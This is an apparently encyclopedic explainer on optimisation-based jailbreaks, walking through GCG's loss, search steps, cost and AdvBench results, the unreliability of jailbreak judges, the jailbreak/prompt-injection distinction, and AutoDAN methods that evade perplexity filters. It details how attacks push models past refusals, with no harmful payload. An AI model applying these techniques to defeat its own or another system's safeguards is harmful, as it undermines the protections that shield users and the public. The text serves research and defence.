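# Optimisation-based jailbreaks of language models and the search for an explanation of why they work

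## Background: refusal, attack by search, and what counts as an explanation

An optimisation-based jailbreak is an input, composed by an algorithm rather than a person, that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends a short string of tokens, called the adversarial suffix, to a request and swaps tokens in it until the model answers. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. The search tries changes and keeps the ones that improve a score, which requires no theory of the model. Explaining why the resulting suffix works is a separate and harder problem.

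### Tokens and the chat template

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The same text can split in more than one way. "Studying" can be a single token or the pair "study" and "ing", to take an example from Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around it picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a longer stretch of reply, $H$ tokens long, is the product of the single steps:

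$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

An example with invented numbers shows why the first token of a reply matters so much. Suppose that after a harmful request a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001, and that after "Sure" it gives the comma, "here" and "is" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn. The opening "Sure, here is" then has a probability of about 0.0006. If the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.5 and the others stay the same, the probability of the whole opening rises to about 0.32.

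The chat program wraps every user message in a template before passing it to the model. In the simplified version that Zou and colleagues give, the template consists of a system instruction, a label for the user, the user's text and a label for the assistant. The user controls only the text between the labels. Real models mark these boundaries with fixed tokens, and those between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer are called the chat template tokens. An adversarial suffix comes directly before these tokens. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last template token, so any information that tips it towards refusal or compliance at that first step must have reached that position.

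### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer holds a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, which starts out as a code for the token itself. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer has two parts, and (leaving out some rescaling) they act in turn:

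$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(h \text{ here and at earlier positions}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h)$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention unit, or head, computes weights over the current position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current position. The weights sum to one, so the more weight a head gives to a suffix, the less it gives to the request and the rest of the prompt. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities.

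Because layers add to the residual stream, a researcher can add or subtract a vector at a middle layer and see whether the model's answer changes. This is a causal intervention, an experiment that changes an internal quantity instead of just recording it. Much of the evidence about jailbreaks comes from such experiments.

### How safety training teaches refusal

A model first learns to continue text from the internet, including objectionable text. Developers then train it further to decline certain requests. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, lists the representative methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and training shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Other methods take the feedback from a model that applies written principles,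 or run automated searches for prompts that bring out unsafe behaviour. All these methods change the weights to make a refusal probable and a compliant answer improbable after a harmful request.

Jain and colleagues tried a simple version of this, and their results show how hard the adjustment is to get right. Training only on harmful requests paired with refusals quickly produces a model that refuses everything, including harmless requests. So they mixed harmful requests into ordinary instruction data at a rate of one in five. When they started from the base model LLaMA-7B, this barely helped, and the model still answered 94% of plain harmful requests, compared with 95% without the mixing. When they started from a model that already followed instructions, the figure fell to 89%. When they also trained the model to make the harmful reply less likely, it degenerated into repeating single words.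 Commercial safety training is far more elaborate and works far better, but the refusal it produces is also a learned tendency. The model can still produce the compliant answer with low probability, and an attack by search looks for an input that raises that probability.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and access

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and elicit outputs it would normally refuse. People often confuse this with prompt injection, where the attack is hidden in material that the model processes on a user's behalf. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's mail. The user is the victim in this case, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection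 (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces prompt injection to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt and assume a boundary between them that current models do not enforce.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap, since injected text may also aim to switch off a refusal. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* accounts for this by treating jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and injection as a method. The US standards institute NIST also distinguishes them, according to the OECD's summary of its taxonomy, which lists prompt injection and "misuse violations" as separate classes.

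Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how changing each input token would affect the score. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. Jain and colleagues add a gray-box case, in which the model's parameters and key parts of the defence stay secret.

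Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away and does not need a suffix. White-box search is therefore of practical interest mostly because its attacks can transfer, meaning that they work on requests or models the search did not target. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on small open models and found that some of them worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. White-box attacks are also useful for research, because researchers need access to a model's weights to examine its internals while an attack is working.

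### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which a specified judge decides that the model complied with the harmful request. Zou and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the behaviour, and acknowledged that deciding this might require human judgement. Human judgement is slow, so early studies often used a keyword list and counted any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal phrase as a success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses a rule of this kind as its primary metric. The rule counts an answer as a jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, is not an error or block message from the provider, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. A judge model reads the same answers as a second check.

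The two kinds of judge can disagree, as in this invented example. A user asks for instructions for [forbidden task] and adds a suffix. The model replies, "Sure, here is a guide. Gather the materials, carry out the task with care, and check the result." The reply contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword list records a success. A judge model instructed to check for specific, usable content records a failure, because the reply contains no information beyond what was in the request.

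Replies like that are common enough to make the count unreliable. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a string-matching judge agreed with a panel of three experts only 56.0% of the time. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a similar check on 100 answers. The keyword judge agreed with the human majority on 62% and counted 53.2% of the real failures as successes, while a GPT-4 judge agreed on 92% and made that mistake 4.8% of the time.

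Judge models are better, but how much better depends heavily on which answers they have to sort. Mu ran six judges on two sets of answers with human labels. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. The weaker judges did worse than their accuracy suggests. The JailbreakBench judge was right on 85.5% of the second set, but only 73 of the 330 answers in that set were real jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right on 78%. More than a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge called successful were not real jailbreaks.

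Schwinn and colleagues (2026) got a much bleaker result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under several attacks, including GCG, and found that judge models did on average only slightly better than chance. They report AUROC, which is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one judge on one model, it was 0.64 under GCG and 0.48 under a GCG variant that uses a judge's verdicts to steer the search.

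The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. For their main accuracy comparison, they also used equal numbers of real and false successes. This selection removes most of the plain refusals, which any judge classifies correctly, and leaves answers that a judge may already have misclassified. Their figures therefore mean that the successes counted in a published ASR need checking, especially when the attack used a judge in its loop, but not that a typical published ASR is no more reliable than chance.

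Agreement among several judges does not guarantee a correct verdict. Schwinn and colleagues found cases where judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Judges also often disagree. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five recent models judged the same 6,840 attempts, and the share they labelled harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. *MultiBreak* (2026) found a gap of about 30% in ASR between two newer judges scoring the same models.

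Even a judge with a fixed accuracy can distort a comparison, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show. If an attack truly succeeds with probability $\alpha$, and the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes but also passes a share FPR of failures, then the expected measurement is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

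Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's TPR and FPR are 0.90 and 0.30 on one model's answers and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other's, the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, a difference due entirely to the judge.

ASR also depends on the number of tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which a rival method scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31, but the rival was scored on the best of 392 sampled answers per request and GCG on a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two scores measure different things. A sound ASR also needs a baseline without any attack. Across the eight open-weight systems that Maple and colleagues tested, 11.08% of answers to the plain requests were already unsafe, and the jailbreaks raised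 that to 18.65%.

### Location, prediction and origin

People who ask why a suffix works may want quite different things, and it helps to keep three levels of explanation apart.

An explanation by *location* identifies the part of the model that a suffix acts through. For example, a researcher might propose that a suffix works by drawing attention at the last template token away from the request in layers 10 to 14. To test this, they leave the suffix in the prompt but restore the attention weights that those layers had without it. If the refusal comes back, the effect runs through attention in those layers, at least in that model.

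*Prediction* concerns which attacks will succeed. A researcher might measure how strongly a model leans towards refusal on 200 fresh requests, with no attack present, and forecast that a given suffix will work on the 80 where the leaning is weakest. Running the suffix on all 200 tests the forecast. The forecast can be right without anyone knowing the mechanism. Its measured accuracy also depends on the judge. If the judge miscounts empty answers as successes, a forecast that looks good may only be predicting the judge's mistakes.

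An account of *origin* explains why training left the sensitivity there. For example, safety training may have changed little beyond the first few words of the answer, so that the model no longer refuses once an attack gets it past those words. Examining a finished model can make this plausible, but testing it directly requires training a second model differently, for instance to break off and refuse partway through an answer, and checking whether suffixes become less effective against it.

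Explaining a jailbreak at one level does not explain it at the others. A researcher could trace a suffix's effect to a few attention heads and still not know which requests the suffix will work on, or why training produced heads that behave that way.

A working attack by itself supplies none of the three. A run of GCG produces a string and a record of an improving score, and any mechanism that makes an affirmative opening likely would produce the same record. Zou and colleagues offered the intuition that an affirmative opening switches the model into a kind of "mode" in which it goes on to comply, but they left it to later work to find out which factors make a suffix reliable on some instructions and not on others.

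## The Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack

Zou and colleagues built GCG from parts already in the literature, and they credit "their careful combination" for its success. Most of those parts come from work with milder aims, such as fooling a news classifier or finding out what a language model has learned.

### Token search before 2023

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, supplied the oldest part, which is a cheap way to estimate what a change of one symbol would do. They attacked a network that sorts news articles into topics character by character. Each character enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ moves the 1 from one place to another. Real text never contains half a character, but the network's arithmetic works on fractions too, so one can compute the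 gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to every entry of the vector. The estimated effect of the swap is then

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible swap at every position, whereas measuring the effects directly would take a separate run for each swap. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the classifier's label for an article from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). Combined with a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts as candidates at once, the method fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when the wrong label had to reach 90% confidence.

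Swapping whole words succeeded much less often. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only near-synonyms of the same part of speech, since replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review ought to change the classifier's answer. Under those rules, they found successful attacks for 41 reviews, or 2% of those they tried.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement that the text keep its meaning and looked for one short sequence that would work on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, shortlisted the most promising tokens for each position and ran a beam search over the shortlists. One target was a model that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made the model label 99.43% of true entailments as contradictions.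 The trigger words matched known biases in the training data, which the model had learned as shortcuts. This explained where the triggers' effect came from, and no comparable explanation existed for GCG's suffixes when they appeared.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used nearly the same search for a harmless purpose. They wanted to know what a language model had learned before any task-specific training, so they searched for extra words that would make it fill in a blank correctly. On film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was 85.2% with a hand-written prompt and 91.4% with the words they found. The best ones were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which shows that gibberish can steer a model outside jailbreaks too. At each step, AutoPrompt takes one position and uses the gradient to shortlist $k$ tokens for it. It also added a check, which GCG kept, that runs the model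 on each of the $k$ altered prompts to see which does best.

### Why text resisted attack

By 2023, attacks on image classifiers had been routine for a decade, while automated attacks on safety-trained chatbots mostly failed. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but can only replace a token with another token. Zou and colleagues note that attacking a model is relatively trivial if the attacker can feed it arbitrary vectors instead of token embeddings. But those vectors generally don't match any real tokens, and public chat interfaces accept only text.

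Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested two of the strongest existing methods, ARCA and GBDA. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) built ARCA on the AutoPrompt idea in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. GBDA optimises a probability distribution over tokens, then selects the most likely ones. The attacker could insert 30 tokens and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time at best and GBDA 1%. The chat template made the task harder because its fixed tokens always separated the attacker's text from the answer.

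Low numbers like these could mean that the models were robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They ran huge numbers of short inputs through GPT-2, an older and smaller model, recorded rare outputs, and tested whether each method could find an input that produced them. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The team also attacked models that accept images, adjusting the pixels, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text optimiser would break text-only models too. GCG, on which Carlini and Nasr also worked, confirmed this within the year.

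Zou and colleagues consider why no one had found the attack sooner, since it changed earlier methods so little. They suggest that the field had inherited its goals from work on text classifiers, where an attack counts only if the altered text keeps roughly the same meaning. HotFlip's synonym rules, for example, enforce this requirement. Fooling a classifier with nonsense text shows little, but the appearance of a prompt hardly matters if it makes a chatbot give out harmful instructions.

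### The loss

GCG needs a number to lower. The obvious choice, the probability of some complete harmful answer, has two drawbacks. There are many possible harmful answers, and the one the attacker writes down may be an unlikely one for this model. It would also fit only a single request. Zou and colleagues instead target an opening that affirms the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is [the thing requested]". This is the target prefix. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $x^\star$ is the target prefix with its $H$ tokens, the attack loss is

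$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

In the invented example from the background section, the probability of "Sure, here is" rose from about 0.0006 to about 0.32, so the loss fell from 7.3 to 1.1. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the loss can be broken down by token. Before the attack, "Sure" accounted for 6.9 of the 7.3.

The target needs to repeat the request because, if it were only the word "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", which makes "Sure" likely and the harmful answer unlikely. Nothing in the loss refers to refusal or harm, so the attack relies on the empirical assumption that a model that begins with the target will go on to give the harmful answer.

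### One step of the search

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats four steps. The numbers are Zou and colleagues' settings for a 20-token suffix.

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the request plus the current suffix. This gives a gradient value $g_{i,v}$ for every suffix position $i$ and every token $v$ in the vocabulary.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient values.
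3. Draw 512 candidates. Each draw picks a position at random, then a token at random from that position's shortlist, and changes only that one token.
4. Run the model forward on all 512 candidates, compute the true loss of each, and keep the one with the lowest.

The estimate behind the shortlist is the one from HotFlip, with the sign reversed because the attacker now wants the loss to fall:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_i \to v) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}$$

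Tokens are drawn uniformly from each shortlist, so the gradient's top-ranked token is no more likely to be chosen than the 256th. The algorithm as written also accepts the best of the 512 candidates even when all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

A toy example shows why the last operation is necessary. The vocabulary has five words (lamp, river, seven, green, fork), and the suffix has two positions, with a shortlist of two words for each. The current suffix is "lamp fork", with a loss of 4.0. All the losses are invented.

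| Swap | Loss predicted by the gradient | True loss | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1: lamp → river | 1.5 | 4.6 | yes |
| Position 1: lamp → seven | 2.6 | 3.7 | yes |
| Position 1: lamp → green | 3.7 | 3.9 | no |
| Position 1: lamp → fork | 4.8 | 4.4 | no |
| Position 2: fork → green | 2.2 | 2.9 | yes |
| Position 2: fork → river | 3.1 | 3.5 | yes |
| Position 2: fork → lamp | 3.9 | 2.7 | no |
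| Position 2: fork → seven | 4.5 | 4.2 | no |

The gradient ranks "river" at position 1 highest. A method that relied only on the gradient would make that swap and raise the loss to 4.6. Suppose GCG draws three of the four shortlisted swaps and misses "river" at position 2. It computes their true losses as 4.6, 3.7 and 2.9, and picks the lowest, which gives "lamp green". The probability of the target prefix roughly triples, from 1.8% to 5.5%. The next step recomputes the gradient, because changing one word changes the effect of the other.

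The search never evaluated the best swap, "lamp" at position 2, because the gradient ranked it too low to make the candidate list. Exact evaluation lets the search reject bad swaps that the gradient ranks too highly, but it can't recover good swaps that were left off the list.

### How good the gradient is

Gradient predictions go wrong because a gradient describes infinitesimal changes, and swapping a token is a large jump. First-order estimates, as Jones and colleagues note, get worse with distance, and ARCA therefore averages gradients taken at several random tokens. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a second problem in the ranking itself. Each token has a code vector, its embedding, and the predicted drop in loss from replacing token $i$ with token $v$ is

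$$-(\mathbf{e}_v - \mathbf{e}_i)^\top \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L} = \|\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}\| \cdot \|\mathbf{e}_v - \mathbf{e}_i\| \cdot \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the jump and the direction of steepest descent. A long jump in a poor direction can therefore outrank a short jump in a good one. With a gradient of length 1, a token at distance 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9, while a token at distance 4 and a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.2. The second token ranks higher although it lies more than 70 degrees off course. It is also the token for which the estimate is least reliable, because it is farther away.

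In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG to find text that strongly activates chosen internal features of the model Gemma 2 2B, a harmless objective, and recorded how the gradient ranked the swaps that helped. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks of the shortlist. The largest improvements came disproportionately from the top, so the gradient is informative but noisy. When they instead drew swaps from the model's own next-token predictions, many of the helpful ones had poor gradient ranks, and the lowest-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The exact pattern need not carry over to jailbreaks, since a jailbreak loss may behave differently from a feature activation.

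Later work on jailbreaks agrees that the gradient need not be precise. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls it "by no means an accurate estimation of the resulting loss". *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) goes further and replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one, arguing that the attack makes its final choice using the exact loss anyway. GCG is perhaps best thought of as a random search over a useful shortlist of tokens. A token's presence in the suffix therefore shows little more than that it lowered the loss when it was added, given the other tokens there at the time.

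### One suffix for many requests

A suffix for a single request is of limited use to an attacker. To find one that works on many, Zou and colleagues keep the suffix $p$ common to all requests and lower the sum of their losses:

$$\min_{p} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m_c} \mathcal{L}_j\big(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p\big)$$

Here $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th request, the double bar means that the suffix follows it, and each request has its own target prefix. The algorithm now builds the shortlist from the sum of the requests' gradients, clipping each gradient to length 1 first so that one request with a steep loss doesn't dominate the sum. It then picks the candidate with the lowest total loss. If several models share a tokenizer, their losses and gradients can go into the same sum. Zou and colleagues used this method to make the suffixes that transferred to commercial chatbots.

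The number of active requests, $m_c$, starts at 1. The algorithm swaps tokens until the suffix succeeds on every active request at once, then adds the next request, and repeats this until all of them (25 in the main experiments) are active. Zou and colleagues found that this schedule gave better results than optimising for all requests from the start, but did not explain why. A plausible reason is that 25 gradients taken at a meaningless initial suffix point in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas a suffix that already works on a few requests is a better starting point for the rest.

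### Cost

A single-request run takes 500 steps of 512 candidates, or 256,000 forward evaluations of the model. Jain and colleagues count 513,000 evaluations (2 × 500 × 513), because they add one per step for the gradient computation and count the two models they attacked together separately. They estimate that this is five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier needs. With 25 active requests, each step needs 25 × 512 = 12,800 evaluations, so a full run of 500 steps could take up to 6.4 million. The actual number is lower because the incremental schedule uses only a few requests in the early steps. Faster variants have since reduced the computation the search needs.

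However, GCG tests only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about the size that Vicuna and Llama-2 use, there are roughly $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG evaluates 256,000 of them and usually succeeds, so there must be many working suffixes, and chains of single-token swaps that lead to them from an arbitrary start while the loss mostly falls. Any explanation of why these suffixes exist must also account for this abundance.

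### AdvBench and the white-box results

To test the attack, Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench. It contains 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, which the attacker must make the model reproduce exactly. It also contains harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions, which the attacker must get the model to make a reasonable attempt to carry out. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand and had a language model without safety training generate the rest from samples of these. The paper gives 500 behaviours, but *SEMA* (2026) points out that the released file contains 520.

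The tests on single models used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open models from 2023. Each method optimised 20 tokens over 500 steps. Besides GBDA and AutoPrompt, the comparison included PEZ, which adjusts continuous vectors and repeatedly maps them to the nearest real tokens. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Method | Exact strings: Vicuna | Exact strings: Llama-2 | One suffix per behaviour: Vicuna | One suffix per behaviour: Llama-2 | Shared suffix, unseen behaviours: Vicuna | Shared suffix, unseen behaviours: Llama-2 |
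|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 95 | 45 | 98 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 99 | 56 | 98 | 84 |

The exact strings give the cleanest comparison, since no judge has to interpret whether an output matches, and they show GCG's lead over AutoPrompt most clearly. The two methods are nearly tied on Vicuna's behaviours, which suggests that Vicuna's refusals were too weak for the test to separate a good optimiser from a fair one.

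The 84% in the last column drew the most attention. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 behaviours and tested it on 100 others, and Llama-2 complied with 84 of them. This is strong evidence that a single string can suppress refusal across many requests, but it is less certain how many kinds of request this covers. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described AdvBench as redundant, with numerous prompts that differ only superficially. Some of the 100 test behaviours were therefore probably very similar to the 25 used for optimisation.

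The Llama-2 results also contain an oddity that Zou and colleagues do not discuss. Suffixes optimised for a single behaviour worked 56% of the time, yet the suffix optimised for 25 behaviours together worked on 88% of them and on 84% of unseen ones. One would expect the tailored suffixes to do better, as they did with AutoPrompt (45% against 36% and 35%). Perhaps optimising for many requests at once pushes the search towards a more general and reliable suffix. But the 56% summarises 100 separate searches, while the 84% describes one suffix from one search. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG runs from identical starting points can end in quite different places, so luck could plausibly explain the difference.

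*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reran GCG on 100 AdvBench behaviours, with a separate suffix for each and GPT-4 as judge. The attack succeeded on 91% of behaviours with a later version of Vicuna-7B, 40% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, 45% with Qwen2.5-7B and 11% with DeepSeek-7B. Putting the optimised tokens before the request instead of after it raised the success rate to 60% on Qwen but lowered it to 35% on Llama-2. Placing the tokens at the end is therefore a convention that suits some models, and an explanation that requires them to come right before the answer cannot cover every case.

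Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that GCG had a success rate of only 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, compared with 62.6% on the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. They attribute the difference to size, arguing that larger models have more complicated loss landscapes. Comparing three models from three developers cannot establish this, because the models also differ in their safety training and in whether they reason before answering. Each run also used only 100 candidates and 200 steps, for a total of 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of the number in the original attack. The result shows that GCG rarely breaks GPT-OSS-20B in such short runs, but not how often a full run would succeed.

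### The reasons on offer

Zou and colleagues justify their loss with the idea of an affirmative "mode". Carlini and colleagues had already reported a similar effect, in which a model that begins with harmful output goes on producing it without further help from the attacker. The high success rates on behaviours fit this idea, since the search optimised only for the opening and the model then produced the rest of the answer.

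Still, calling the pattern a "mode" doesn't explain what changes inside the model or why the change would last. The pattern also has exceptions. In one of Carlini and colleagues' attacks, Vicuna produced the target abusive phrase, then wrote that it was only kidding and offered polite assistance. Tan and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-0.5B suggest many more exceptions. In their tests, 93.3% of answers contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 62.6% harmful, so at least 32% of the answers without a refusal phrase were not judged harmful. Some of those failures may be due to the limited abilities of a very small model. A proper test of the idea is to write the opening for the model, without any suffix, and see whether it continues. Later researchers did this when they studied how much of safety training's effect is in the first words of an answer.

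The other puzzle is why GCG outperforms AutoPrompt when the two differ in only one respect. AutoPrompt picks a position first and tests swaps only there, while GCG spreads its candidates over all positions. Zou and colleagues call this change "seemingly minor" and its effect "surprisingly large", but do not explain it. The toy example suggests part of an answer. A method that commits to position 1 can reach a loss of 3.7 at best, while a swap at position 2 would bring it to 2.9. When some positions allow much better swaps than others at a given step, choosing a position blindly wastes many steps.

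The published settings suggest another partial explanation for GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt. Both methods had a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and drew 512 candidates per step. AutoPrompt changes only one position per step, so it has at most 256 different swaps to test, and at least half of its candidates would be duplicates. GCG draws from 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps and rarely repeats one. If the baseline ran as described, GCG tested about twice as many distinct candidates for the same nominal amount of computation. It is unclear whether this accounts for much of the gap between 3% and 57% on Llama-2's exact strings, but rerunning AutoPrompt with a shortlist of 512 or more tokens would help to answer that. The difference in candidates would explain why the optimiser finds low losses, but not why the model is so easy to manipulate.

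Some of the suffixes contained readable fragments, even though the search began from an arbitrary string and followed noisy gradients. One roughly told the model to restate the first sentence beginning with "Sure". A suffix like that may work partly as an ordinary instruction. Others had no such structure, and Zou and colleagues suggest that the readable one may be just one of a handful of possible solutions.

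"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" ends with questions about whether training a model on such attacks would make it resist them, whether the model would keep its abilities, whether more of the usual safety training would already help, and whether changes to pretraining could prevent the problem altogether.

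## AutoDAN and other searches that do not rely on nonsense suffixes

GCG's gibberish is effective but easy to notice. A defender can run each incoming prompt through a language model and compute its perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each position. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score very high, so a simple threshold blocks most GCG suffixes. In October 2023 two teams published attacks that write readable text instead. Both named their attack AutoDAN, after "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a family of hand-written jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. Apart from the name and GCG's attack loss, the two methods have little in common.

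### Breeding a hand-written jailbreak

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly recombines the better ones. The population starts as one hand-written DAN prompt and a language model's paraphrases of it. A candidate's fitness is its attack loss with the sign reversed. Computing it requires the target model's token probabilities but no gradients.

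Each round searches at two levels. At the sentence level, the algorithm adjusts word choice. It calculates the average fitness of the prompts that contain each word, averages that with the word's score from the previous round, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with the highest-scoring words. Fitness is the negative of the loss. For example, if three prompts have losses of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.6, and the first two contain "reply" where the third has "answer", then in the first round "reply" scores −1.2 and "answer" scores −2.6, so the algorithm puts "reply" into the third prompt.

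At the paragraph level, the algorithm rearranges whole sentences. It keeps the fittest prompts unchanged and picks parents for the rest at random, favouring fitter prompts. It then swaps sentences between pairs of parents at several breakpoints, and the language model paraphrases some of the offspring. The search stops when the target's answer contains no stock refusal phrase or when the budget runs out.

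Liu and colleagues built a separate prompt for each of the 520 AdvBench behaviours. The table gives success rates in per cent according to a judge model, and the perplexity of the Llama-2 prompts under GPT-2.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Perplexity (Llama-2 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN, no search | 33.9 | 35.4 | 3.5 | 23 |
| GCG | 87.5 | 97.5 | 43.1 | 1,028 |
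| AutoDAN, paragraph level only | 95.0 | 94.6 | 58.5 | 40 |
| AutoDAN, both levels | 91.7 | 93.7 | 65.6 | 54 |

The word-level search helped only on Llama-2, the hardest of the three targets. Liu and colleagues ran Llama-2 without a system prompt, and they acknowledge that the genetic algorithm does poorly when the model has a robust one.

The prompts also transferred well to other models. Those built on Llama-2 succeeded on 70% of requests on Vicuna, compared with 13% for GCG's suffixes. Part of that lead comes from the starting point, because the unoptimised DAN prompt already succeeds on 34% of requests there. But on GPT-3.5 the DAN prompt succeeded on only 4% of requests and the evolved prompts on 73%, so the search also contributes a great deal. Tests of the method's separate parts on Llama-2 likewise show that both the starting prompt and the search matter. A basic version that starts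 from a plain instruction to answer every query reached 28%. Starting from DAN raised this to 42%, adding mutation by paraphrase raised it to 58%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 66%.

The fitness function is GCG's loss, so these results show that readable text can lower that loss too. The gibberish comes from GCG's search method, and an explanation that depends on meaningless tokens can account for only some of the inputs that make "Sure, here is" likely.

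### Writing a suffix token by token

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, start without a template and write the suffix from left to right, as a language model would. If $a$ is the request plus the text so far and $x^\star$ the target prefix, a candidate token $x$ receives the score

$$S(x) = w \log p(x^\star \mid a, x) + \log p(x \mid a)$$

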